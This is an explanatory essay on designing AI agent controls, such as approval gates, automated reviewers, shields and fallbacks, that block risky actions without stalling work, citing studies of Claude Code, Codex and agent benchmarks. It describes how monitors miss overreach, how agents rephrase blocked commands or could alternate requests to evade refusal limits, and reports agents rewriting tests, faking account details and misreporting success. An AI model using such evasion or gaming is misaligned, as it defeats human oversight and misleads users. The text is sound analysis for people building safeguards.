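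California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) includes these limits among rules adopted in April, along with training and licensing requirements for remote assistants. The limits cover contact with officials, so they would have made the 53 minutes on hold a clear violation, but a car could still wait an hour at a dark traffic signal for a remote assistant to answer it without breaking them. Answering an official's call also doesn't ensure that the car gets moved. San Francisco's fire department told the city that remote workers sometimes can't move a car, so firefighters have to do it.

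Meeting a 30-second limit on the cars' own requests would take a lot of spare capacity. In the simple queue, the share of requests that take longer than $t$ minutes is $e^{-(20-\lambda)t}$. To answer 99% of them within half a minute, staff who can handle 20 a minute could accept no more than about 10.8 a minute, so they would have to be free nearly half the time. Even if requests took 12 seconds on average, about 8% would exceed the limit. Someone would still have to decide what the car should do when the time runs out.

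Waymo opposes a related standard, a fixed response time for passengers who contact customer support. It argues that staffing needs will change as the fleet grows and the cars become able to handle more situations alone, so a fixed standard would hinder innovation. It proposes that operators instead describe the response times they expect. The December blackout weakens this argument, because an expected response time is most likely to be wrong in an emergency.

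Under the new reporting rules, operators must report each "vehicle immobilization", which means a stop in an active lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the car or a person drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, gets its answer and drives on doesn't meet that definition. More than 96% of the long stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on, so they would not have appeared in the DMV's reports. A separate regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports of them as confidential.

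Another bill, SB 1246, would set statewide standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend to stranded cars in person. It was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026).

Faster answers also have to be correct. In a 2026 inquiry by Senator Markey's office, every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car cast doubt on that claim. If the cars can't reliably reject a bad answer, pressure to clear a queue quickly could lead a stalled car to drive when it shouldn't.

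## How can an AI control block an action without stopping the task?

A control can block an action without stopping the task if it tells the agent why, lets it try something else, and hands the problem to a person or a more limited system when that fails. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. The result depends heavily on how the agent responds, because some agents find a safer route while others repeat the blocked action in a different form or break another rule to finish.

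### Nineteen runs, none completed

Coding agents sometimes report that a program passed its tests when the tests ran on an earlier version. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a control system to prevent such mix-ups. The system refuses a step unless all the records agree exactly on the task, the version of the files, the report and the reviewer. It compares versions using digests, short codes that change whenever a file's contents change.

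Zhao and colleagues tried it on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. They gave each run 30 minutes, then used hidden tests to score the repair, whether or not LoopSkill had approved it. Two of the 60 runs produced no valid score.

| Arrangement | Correct repairs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| One coding agent | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| A coding agent and an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 | 58% |
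| Coding agent, reviewer and LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 37% |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached formal completion, even though seven contained a correct repair. With so few runs, the true completion rate could be as high as about 15%, but even that would be too low to be useful to a company.

Most of the failures appear to be record-keeping errors. In eight runs, the agent's report did not meet LoopSkill's requirements, often because the agent had chosen the wrong digest or reference for a repair that already existed. Six runs failed at the start because the system could not register who was doing which task. In three, an agent sent a message and got no usable acknowledgement. LoopSkill did not resend it because the work might already have been under way, so the run was stuck, much like a database waiting for a crashed coordinator. In the last two, an agent broke a rule, in one case by opening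 a private file.

Zhao and colleagues would keep the checks but have ordinary software fill in the digests and references, because language models copy long codes unreliably. This change should not reduce safety, since the records would still have to match.

They call the study exploratory because they had planned 140 runs and cut the number to 60 after seeing interim results. They had chosen the 20 tasks earlier, without looking at outcomes, but the decision to stop there came afterwards. The comparison is also small. LoopSkill failed on four tasks that the agent with a reviewer solved, and never did better. If the two arrangements were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same one with probability

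$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^4 = 0.125.$$

LoopSkill might do better on longer jobs, since its start-up work takes up part of the 30 minutes. The study also didn't count how many bad steps LoopSkill stopped, so nobody can say how much safety it gained in exchange for the lost repairs.

### How auto mode handles a refusal

Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode for users who might otherwise switch off permission prompts altogether. An action goes through these steps:

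1. If the action only reads files or edits files inside the project folder, it runs without a check. Users can review and undo such edits with ordinary software tools. Narrow permissions that the user has already granted still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. For everything else, an AI model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
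3. If the quick verdict is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still decides to block, the action does not run. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running with no user present, the process ends.

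Reconsidering the actions flagged by the quick verdict reduces false alarms but misses more overreach. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of overreach missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases. The 17% is about nine cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

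The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the model to allow an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

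### What a false block costs

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session contains many actions. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions that need checking, all of them harmless, and every refusal ends the session. If each action has the same chance of a false block, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is

$$0.996^{500} \approx 0.13.$$

The check's false blocks would end about 87% of such sessions. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, because an agent working with an unusual server may trigger the same one repeatedly. More sessions would then have no false blocks, and the rest would have several.

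Letting the agent continue can change the result greatly, depending on whether its next attempt is also refused. The session of 500 actions contains about two false blocks on average. If each retry is refused with probability $r$, a false block leads to three refusals in a row with probability $r^2$, so the chance that the session stops is roughly $1-e^{-2r^2}$.

| What happens after a false block | Sessions that stop early |
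|---|---:|
| The session ends at once | 87% |
| The agent retries, and 60% of retries fail the check | 51% |
| The agent retries, and 30% of retries fail the check | 16% |
| The agent retries, and 10% of retries fail the check | 2% |

An agent that keeps proposing nearly the same command therefore gains much less from being allowed to continue. The retry percentages are invented, because Anthropic says only that the agent "usually finds an alternative path".

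The limit of 20 refusals per session causes a different problem for very long jobs. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would reach the limit after about 5,000 checked actions on average. A user who is present can tell the agent to carry on, but an unattended agent's session would end even if all 20 blocks were mistakes.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, avoids this by counting only recent refusals. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's automated reviewer interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The limit on refusals in a row would not be enough by itself, because any approved action resets the count, so an agent could alternate harmless requests with dangerous ones and never reach three.

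Codex users can also approve a single retry of a refused action. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. This is much narrower than a rule allowing every Python command, which some users write for themselves.

### Does the agent find another way?

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals. After the seven refusals in their sample, the agent continued by a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Cursor also returns an explanation with each block, to keep its check from adding more approval prompts.

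By April 2026, OpenAI staff used the automated reviewer for most of their work in the Codex desktop application, measured by the amount of text processed, and the share was growing. This mildly supports the claim that controls last longer when work can continue. However, the users worked for the company that made the reviewer, and the figure covers only its early months.

Weaker models recover less well. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a command immediately after seeing it fail. When exact repeats were blocked, some models changed the word order or the quotation marks. One kept the same faulty command and added pieces of the error message. These were failed commands, not dangerous ones, but a safety check that recognises only exact wording would have the same weakness.

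*The Verifier Tax* measured what happened after a safety check refused an agent's action in simulated airline and retail customer service. The agents ran on two small open models. Of 2,414 streaks of refusals, more than 95% ended after one refusal, and only 28 reached three. In those 28, the reason for refusal was the same each time, so the agent had evidently stopped making progress, and more retries would hardly have helped. The test software then followed a fail-open rule and let the last proposed action through, but only one of the 28 tasks succeeded.

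These figures support a low limit on consecutive refusals. They also show that counting refusals is not enough, because an agent can get past the check and still fail at the task. In nearly 85% of cases where an action was blocked or rejected, the agent didn't find a safe alternative that completed the task. Setups with a check also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as an agent working alone.

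### Blocked actions and unsafe successes

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the 2026 survey of agent safety, concludes more broadly from that study that blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that agents complete tasks safely. The check could catch nearly all forbidden actions, but agents in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule.

Many of the other successes were unsafe. In one retail task, a customer hesitated to give personal details, and the agent looked up an account under "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and opened the account. The agent then completed the task, which would have counted as a success if scored only on completion. *The Verifier Tax* recommends a stricter check that rejects any customer or order number the agent did not get from the shop's records.

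The survey goes too far when it summarises the finding as enforcement reducing safe completion. In the original results, safe completion was never lower with a check than without one:

| Model and task | No check | General check | Check with the safety rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
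| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The agents did poorly on these tasks both with and without the checks. A refusal by itself lowered the success rate only slightly. Agents succeeded on 18.7% of tasks with a refusal but no technical error, compared with 21.3% of tasks with neither. They succeeded on only 7.7% of tasks with both, so fixing technical errors might help blocked agents more than allowing extra retries.

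The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because the finding rests on a single study in a narrow setting. Larger models may recover much better. The survey also describes Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing its next command and steers it to one that the rules permit, so the agent never has to recover from a refusal. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

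### When a gate raises the success rate

Ordinary blocking can sometimes also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline booking simulation whose software allows changes that the airline's policy forbids. If an agent cancels a ticket against the policy, the software reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that the cancellation went through properly. Silent mistakes like this, which leave the final database wrong without producing an error message, made up 78% of the failures observed in the study.

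One study added four gates, written as ordinary code, to an AI agent. Before a cancellation, for example, one gate looks up the booking and checks it against the fare rules. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent gets a reason and can plan again. With GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the estimated share of tasks it would complete on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

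The gates helped because the blocked action would have ruined the task. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on tasks where a gate intervened, with no clear change on the others. The benchmark counts a task as successful if the database ends in the state that the policy requires, so correctly refusing a cancellation can count as success even if the customer leaves unhappy.

Reddy and colleagues also checked each gate's refusals against the correct solutions. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals and produced nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Across the four gates, about a fifth of refusals were false blocks. The overall success rate would have concealed these errors, so a company that installed all four gates because the average improved would have included the baggage gate.

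The gain depends on the software behind the gate. In a retail simulation whose software already rejects forbidden changes, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, though the difference could be chance. Part of the drop came from a programming error that made the gates refuse corrected requests. With a newer model, GPT-5.2, the airline gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. On one airline task, the agent with the cheaper model kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

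These results differ from Ray's, in which a strict gate lowered the share of tasks completed. Ray's gates rated how suspicious an action looked, while the airline gates looked up facts that settle whether a change is allowed. Few of an office agent's rules can be checked this way, but for those that can, a lookup will probably block fewer legitimate actions than a model's suspicion rating would.

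Another way to avoid a refusal is to withhold a tool until the agent is allowed to use it. *Concordat* (2026) did this for a rule that customers must confirm a change before the agent makes it. Under pressure from impatient simulated customers, an ordinary agent broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with one model and 13 of 50 with another. The Concordat agent never broke it, mostly because it didn't have the tools to make changes until the customer said yes.

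Task success did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but in 13 runs with the first model, only the ordinary agent passed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after the customer repeatedly refused to confirm. The fix was three sentences of instruction telling the agent that pushback is neither a yes nor a reason to transfer the customer, and that it should restate the change and ask again.

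### Handing over to a simpler controller

When the agent can't find an acceptable action, another system may be able to continue the task in a more limited way. Control engineers have used such fallbacks for decades. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. If a monitor detects danger, a simple controller that engineers trust takes over until the machine is safely away from it, and then the complex controller resumes. The F-16's ground-collision system works similarly.

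The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a warehouse robot moves towards a shelf at speed $v$, its brakes slow it at rate $a$, and the monitor checks every $\tau$ seconds. The simple controller only brakes. It must take over while the distance to the shelf is still at least

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau.$$

A robot moving at 4 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 4 metres to stop. With ten checks a second, it can travel another 0.4 metres between checks, so the monitor must allow $4 + 0.4 = 4.4$ metres. A monitor that waited until the robot was 3 metres away would be too late.

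The safety argument holds even if the complex controller performs badly, which makes it appealing for AI systems that nobody fully understands. But it doesn't show that the robot ever delivers anything. If the complex controller always steers toward the same shelf, the robot will brake, return control to the complex controller, and brake again, over and over. To show that the robot makes progress, we must also assume that the complex controller eventually chooses a clear route.

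For the approval gate on Friday evening, the fallback could be a small program that holds Saturday's invoices for the affected customers. It can't correct the database, but it prevents the double invoices, and a reviewer can release the right ones on Monday. Somebody has to write and test such a program for each kind of blocked action. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending a payment or an email, also take effect all at once, so they have no equivalent of a braking distance.

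### Rules that block every option

A *shield* is a rule that overrides the choices of a learned controller. Engineers use shields with neural networks, including those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) describes a version in which the network scores every available action. If a rule blocks the highest-scoring action, the system takes the next highest that is allowed, so work continues as long as one action remains allowed.

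Rules that are each sensible can together block every action. In Katz's example, a network can choose between two actions, and one rule blocks the first action for certain inputs. To keep the network from always choosing the second action, another engineer adds a rule that blocks it once after it has occurred three times in a row. If one of those inputs keeps arriving, the two rules eventually block both actions and the system deadlocks.

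An office could easily adopt two reasonable rules that together block a task. One might require an agent to read a customer's record before changing it, while another, added after a privacy complaint, forbids reading records at weekends. The agent then couldn't correct any record on a Saturday.

Katz suggests running an automatic search for deadlocks whenever somebody adds a rule. The search either shows that there are none or produces a sequence of inputs that leads to one, from which engineers can see which rules conflict. This works for a model small enough to search, but an agent that writes its own commands has far too many choices to list.

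An action that no rule may block also prevents deadlock. DeepRM, a system that assigns computing jobs to machines, can choose one of five waiting jobs or "pass" and wait for running jobs to finish. A shield stops it from choosing an empty place in the queue but never blocks "pass", so it always has an allowed action. For a coding agent, that action could be asking the user. But a system that passes forever does no work, so the option guarantees progress only if passing eventually makes useful work possible, as it does when running jobs finish and free their machines.

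### Continuing with a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can fall back to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a message, so the conversation continues instead of ending in a refusal. According to Anthropic's help pages, users can turn this switching off. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit and retry it or send it to the less capable model manually.

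This arrangement is looser than Simplex because nobody has proved that the weaker model is safe. It is only expected to do less harm with a dangerous request. If the control wrongly blocks a harmless biology question, an answer from a somewhat weaker model may be good enough, but a user who needs the stronger model's ability is still blocked.

Anthropic at first handled requests for help with building frontier language models differently. According to the system card (the safety document released with the model), quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguards would make Fable 5's help less effective without notifying the user, rather than switch to another model. After AI researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers using its programming interface would receive a reason.

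The change didn't give researchers the stronger model's help, but it gave them an answer they could act on. Someone who knows about the switch can rephrase the request, use another product or accept the weaker result. If quality drops without notice, a researcher might spend days looking for a fault in their own work. A fallback therefore counts as a definite answer only if the user is told about it.

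### Tasks that an agent cannot complete within the rules

Sometimes an agent can't finish a task without breaking a rule, and telling it to keep trying can then do harm. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents three computer operations tasks that a documented rule made impossible. Pushing the agents to persist raised the rate of violations in every model tested. A user who asked questions returned the rate to its level without the pressure, while quiet users made little difference.

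In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found a similar effect with retries. They altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. One test, for instance, required the answer 3 where a correct program returns 2. The instructions took priority, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by rewriting the test. Averaged over the models, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised success on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Inviting an agent to try another way after a refusal may also increase cheating.

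The agents cheated less when they had a permitted way to stop. Zhong and colleagues told them to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run and flagged it for a person. On one set of impossible tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, perhaps because agents sometimes gave up on work they could have done. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

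*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested reporting channels on eight models. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Giving the models a tool for reporting such flaws led to more reports, but was not enough on its own. When the models also had a policy on using the tool, six of the eight stopped hacking entirely and solved as many tasks as before. The reports named the actual flaw in 99.4% of cases.

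The models usually knew about the flaw and could always have mentioned it in their answers, but rarely did. This suggests that an agent blocked by a gate needs explicit permission to report that it is stuck, and instructions on when to do so. Such a report does not finish the work. In *ImpossibleBench*, the run ends and the task stays impossible until somebody corrects the test.

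## What should happen when a reviewer never answers?

When a reviewer doesn't answer in time, a gate can allow the action, refuse it, pass the request to another reviewer, let the agent continue in a more limited way, or keep waiting. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a database that has no backup, a prompt refusal is usually better than permission or an endless wait. But halting isn't always safe, because some delays do harm. Time limits can also weaken a control. According to a disputed study, drugs that American regulators approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. An adversary who can delay a reviewer can exploit whatever rule applies when time runs out.

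### A deletion request at two in the morning

Suppose an AI agent looks after the servers of an online shop. At 2 a.m., it finds that a disk will be full by 5 a.m., and the shop won't be able to record orders after that. It asks permission to delete an old customer database that nobody has opened for 90 days. The reviewer has 15 minutes to answer but is asleep until 7 a.m. The agent doesn't know that the accountants open this database once a year.

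If the gate allows the deletion at 2:15, the shop stays open and the accountants lose their records. This rule guarantees progress for every request but gives up the safety property, because an unapproved action takes effect. It suits actions that are easy to undo. *Set Human Oversight*, HiveMQ's documentation for its industrial AI agents, suggests judging this by whether and how quickly people can restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the system will act on the result before they do. The deletion might pass this test if there is a tested backup, but an email to a customer would fail because the customer may read it within seconds.

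If the gate refuses at 2:15, the database survives and the agent has its answer by the deadline. The deletion doesn't happen even if it was right, but the agent still has almost three hours to free some space another way, such as by compressing old log files.

Passing the request to somebody else keeps the safety property and may also produce a real decision. If each of three colleagues has an even chance of answering in time, independently of the others, at least one will answer with probability

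$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875.$$

Colleagues in the same time zone tend to be asleep at the same time, so the true figure would be lower. The list of reviewers is also finite, so the company still has to decide what happens if the last one doesn't answer.

As a more limited step, the agent could disconnect the database and move it to cheaper storage, which frees the disk without destroying anything. If a forgotten program still needs the data, that program will fail, and an engineer can reconnect the database in the morning. The company has to permit this step in advance, though, or the gate will hold it for approval too.

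If the gate keeps waiting, the database is safe but the disk fills at five, two hours before the reviewer wakes up. Waiting suits actions that can't be undone and aren't urgent, as long as someone is sure to check the queue.

| When time runs out | What it keeps | What it gives up | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Progress for every request | The safety property | Easy to undo, costly to delay |
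| Refuse | Safety, and an answer by the deadline | The action, even if it was right | Hard to undo, with other ways to continue |
| Ask another reviewer | Safety, and progress if somebody answers | Any guarantee once the list runs out | Hard to undo and costly to delay |
| Continue in a limited form | Safety and part of the benefit | The full result | Those with a reversible substitute |
| Wait | Safety | Any limit on the delay | Hard to undo, cheap to delay |

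The outcomes can also be combined. A sensible rule for the shop would be to phone two more people, move the database if neither answers by three o'clock, and refuse the deletion until somebody has looked at it.

### What current guidance recommends

Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, publishes design advice for agent developers. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval without time limits or escalation paths as a common mistake, because agents then stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. It recommends notifying secondary reviewers, escalating to management, or using a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". The developer chooses the time limit.

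AWS also warns against sending every action to a person, since tired reviewers approve without looking. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. An agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, tells an operator about medium-risk ones, and needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. The security advice classes deleting data as higher-risk, so the shop's request would need approval. If nobody answered, the request would normally be refused.

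The method for sorting actions by risk also has to resist manipulation. AWS advises against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because that text could cause the model to classify a dangerous action as low-risk. Ordinary rules should determine the final classification.

Badly written waiting code can also end a session without anyone choosing to end it. On one of Amazon's services for running agents, a program that blocks its own health check while it waits for a reviewer looks as if it has crashed, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes without a response.

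In HiveMQ's software, by contrast, if a developer asks for human review but sets nothing else, the agent waits five minutes and then acts as if somebody had approved. For high-impact actions such as deleting records, HiveMQ recommends a stricter setting that rejects the action when time runs out. For overnight runs, it suggests alerting somebody on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or, for actions that can tolerate it, using a short time limit after which the agent proceeds. A developer who kept the five-minute default for the shop's agent would lose the database at 2:05.

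Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a stricter arrangement. While a request is pending, the software that controls the agent must reject every attempt to change the object concerned, whatever the agent's permissions. The agent may still read data and plan. The proposal is an individual's internet draft, which anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not adopted it.

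The draft does limit how long each reviewer has. A company must choose in advance what happens when a reviewer's time runs out:

- The request goes to the next person on a list, which is the default while names remain.
- The object stays suspended until somebody resolves the matter by hand.
- The session ends and the agent loses its permission to act.
- The action goes ahead automatically, but only in restricted cases and after a separate policy check. This option is never available for actions the company has classed as high-value.

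If no one on the list answers, the default is suspension. Suppose the shop lists three people with 15 minutes each. Sato's draft allows up to 30 seconds to notify each new person, so the last one's time runs out by about 2:46, and the database is then suspended with no further deadline. The time limits guarantee that three people will be asked, but not that the agent will get an answer. Under the draft's default, the agent can therefore stall indefinitely, which AWS tells developers to avoid, although a company can choose to end the session instead.

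The draft handles old requests more carefully than most approval systems. If the agent's overall task ends while a request is pending, the software must cancel the request and end the session. This prevents a reviewer from approving a deletion at seven for a job that somebody cancelled at four.

It also gives an example of limited continuation. When an agent has used 80% of its budget, the software asks a person what to do but lets the agent continue to the next natural breakpoint, a stopping place the agent declared beforehand. The agent then stops even if nobody has replied. But if the budget is completely spent, Sato requires the agent to stop at once, even in the middle of a task.

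### The case for halting without limit

Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, defends a gate that may wait forever. Because the facts behind an approval can change before the agent acts, Fernandez's gate works out whether the agent has authority from the facts at the moment of action. There are three possible results:

- If the gate has all the facts it needs and they permit the action, it executes the action.
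- If it has all the facts and they forbid the action, it denies it.
- If a necessary fact is missing, too uncertain or inconsistent with the others, it halts.

One of Fernandez's examples uses an account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator, and tolerates uncertainty of up to 0.2 in each. If the risk indicator has an uncertainty of 0.1 and everything else is in order, the payment goes through. If the uncertainty is 0.35, the gate halts the payment, even if the indicator's best estimate suggests low risk.

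Separating a denial from a halt helps the agent decide what to do next. The shop's agent should drop the deletion if it is denied, but if it is halted because nobody has confirmed that a backup exists, it can check whether one does. Many policy systems give the same refusal in both cases.

After a halt, a recovery loop tries to obtain what is missing:

1. Identify the facts that prevented a decision.
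2. Direct the monitoring system to that gap.
3. Collect more information or reduce the scope of the action. If neither works, the system may return to its last consistent state.
4. Evaluate the agent's authority again.
5. Continue if there is now a definite result. Otherwise stay halted or escalate.

Fernandez proves that this loop eventually ends if every missing fact becomes available in finite time, the checks finish, and the facts stay unchanged long enough for the gate to evaluate them. This is a conditional progress guarantee like the one for Paxos Commit, and it depends almost entirely on those conditions. If the missing fact is the opinion of a reviewer who is asleep, the theorem guarantees progress only once the reviewer wakes up and answers. The loop may also end in a denial, so the theorem guarantees a decision but not that the work will continue.

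Fernandez acknowledges that a gate may stay halted indefinitely if a fact it needs never appears, and that this replaces wrong actions with no action. In the published code, the loop waits for an update and retries, with no limit on attempts. Fernandez considers this tradeoff right for safety-critical systems because "halting is always preferable to acting without constructible authority."

There is a good argument for this. People can usually recover from a delay but not from the loss of the only copy of a database. A gate that acts on incomplete facts will sometimes act wrongly, and its owner may not find out for months, whereas a halt is visible at once. But the argument doesn't justify the word "always", and Fernandez leaves testing in real systems to future work.

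### When stopping does harm

The disk keeps filling after the agent halts, so whether halting is safe depends on what happens in the meantime. The warfarin alert in Philadelphia and the robotaxi in front of an ambulance both blocked an action while the danger grew elsewhere.

In an example from HiveMQ's documentation, an agent in a factory detects failed quality checks and asks permission to stop the production line. Because stopping the line is a high-impact action, the system rejects the request if nobody answers within ten minutes. The factory then keeps making faulty products, even though the rule looks cautious because it prevents the agent from acting. If the fault could injure someone, the cautious default would be to allow the stop.

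But stopping can be dangerous too. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that even pressing an escalator's red button without cause can injure riders. Chemical plants need a planned sequence of steps to shut down. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't settle what counts as a safe state. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains when a system may resume.

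Perez's other evidence supports Fernandez. In about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, nobody stopped the system. Two language models classified the incidents under rules fixed in advance. This suggests that people often fail to stop systems when they should. However, like accident reports, a collection of harmful incidents will tend to miss the harmless actions that people stopped for no good reason.

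A small calculation shows when waiting costs more than acting. Let $p$ be the chance that the deletion is a mistake, $H$ the harm if it is, $c$ the cost of each hour that the shop is closed, and $W$ the number of such hours. Waiting is cheaper than allowing the deletion if

$$c\,W < p\,H.$$

Suppose the shop loses \$1,000 an hour while it is closed, losing the database would cost \$200,000, and 2% of such requests are mistakes. Allowing the deletion then has an expected cost of \$4,000. Waiting from five until seven costs \$2,000, so on Wednesday the company should wait. If the request comes at five on Saturday morning and nobody looks until seven on Monday, the shop is closed for 50 hours and loses \$50,000. Waiting is then far worse than allowing the deletion, even though the deletion can't be undone.

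If a backup reduces the harm of a mistake to \$500, the expected cost of allowing the deletion is \$10, which the shop loses in 36 seconds of waiting. Reversibility can therefore matter more than the length of the wait.

Fernandez could object that a gate halts because it lacks facts, so nobody knows $p$. That is a fair objection to using the formula at two in the morning, but it doesn't justify the word "always", because an unknown risk of a mistake still has to be weighed against a known loss that grows by the hour. The objection better supports the limited option. Moving the database might cost \$50, and the company can choose it without knowing whether the deletion would have been a mistake. Fernandez's design allows for this, since one of its outcomes narrows the agent's permissions and evaluates the request again.

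### Approvals made just before a deadline

A deadline can weaken a control even if missing the deadline never leads to automatic approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has agreed to target times for reviewing most new drugs. The targets serve as a progress guarantee, and the process fails closed because a drug remains unapproved if the FDA misses one.

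Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA drug approvals bunched together in the weeks before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

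These estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved near the deadline were withdrawn, but the confidence interval is consistent with 2.6% to 36%.

FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the same journal, and Carpenter and colleagues defended the finding in their reply. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. This adds some support, though it isn't an independent replication, since the lead author and the regulator are the same.

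Riskier drugs may reach the deadline more often because difficult applications take longer. But difficulty alone doesn't fit the evidence well, because the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which should include some of the hardest cases. The researchers could not assign deadlines at random, so the question remains open.

If deadlines did cause the problems, a fail-closed rule isn't enough to protect a gate. A reviewer with an hour to decide may approve ten unread requests at minute 58, and the log will show ten human approvals within the limit. The company could check for this by comparing how often somebody later had to reverse approvals made in the last few minutes with how often they had to reverse earlier ones.

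### Emergency access that became routine

Another way to guarantee progress is to let people override a control and check afterwards whether they had good reason. Hospitals do this with patient records. Doctors and nurses can normally open only certain records, but a patient may arrive unconscious in a department that has never treated them. Staff can then open the record by giving a reason, and the software logs the access.

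In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined how often staff used this kind of exception in a Norwegian hospital system. In one month, about 43% of roughly 12,000 users used one, and they opened the records of about 54% of roughly 99,000 patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

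The safety of such an arrangement depends on the check afterwards. Staff often chose a standard reason or entered something uninformative, and the log was too large for anyone to audit for misuse. Even at one minute per patient, reviewing a month of exceptions for 53,000 patients would take nearly 900 hours, more than a month of full-time work for five people.

The study doesn't show that staff misused the records. Most of these accesses may have been a normal part of treating patients, which would mean the ordinary rules were too narrow for staff to do their jobs. Røstad and Edsberg recommended using the logs to find out what regular access should cover, which would leave few enough exceptions for someone to read.

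The same could happen to the shop's gate. If an engineer on call can release any blocked action by typing a reason, no request has to wait until seven. But if half of all requests go through this way, the company has replaced prior approval with a log that nobody reads. An override needs a limit on how often people use it, or at least somebody who notices when its use grows.

### An adversary who can delay the reviewer

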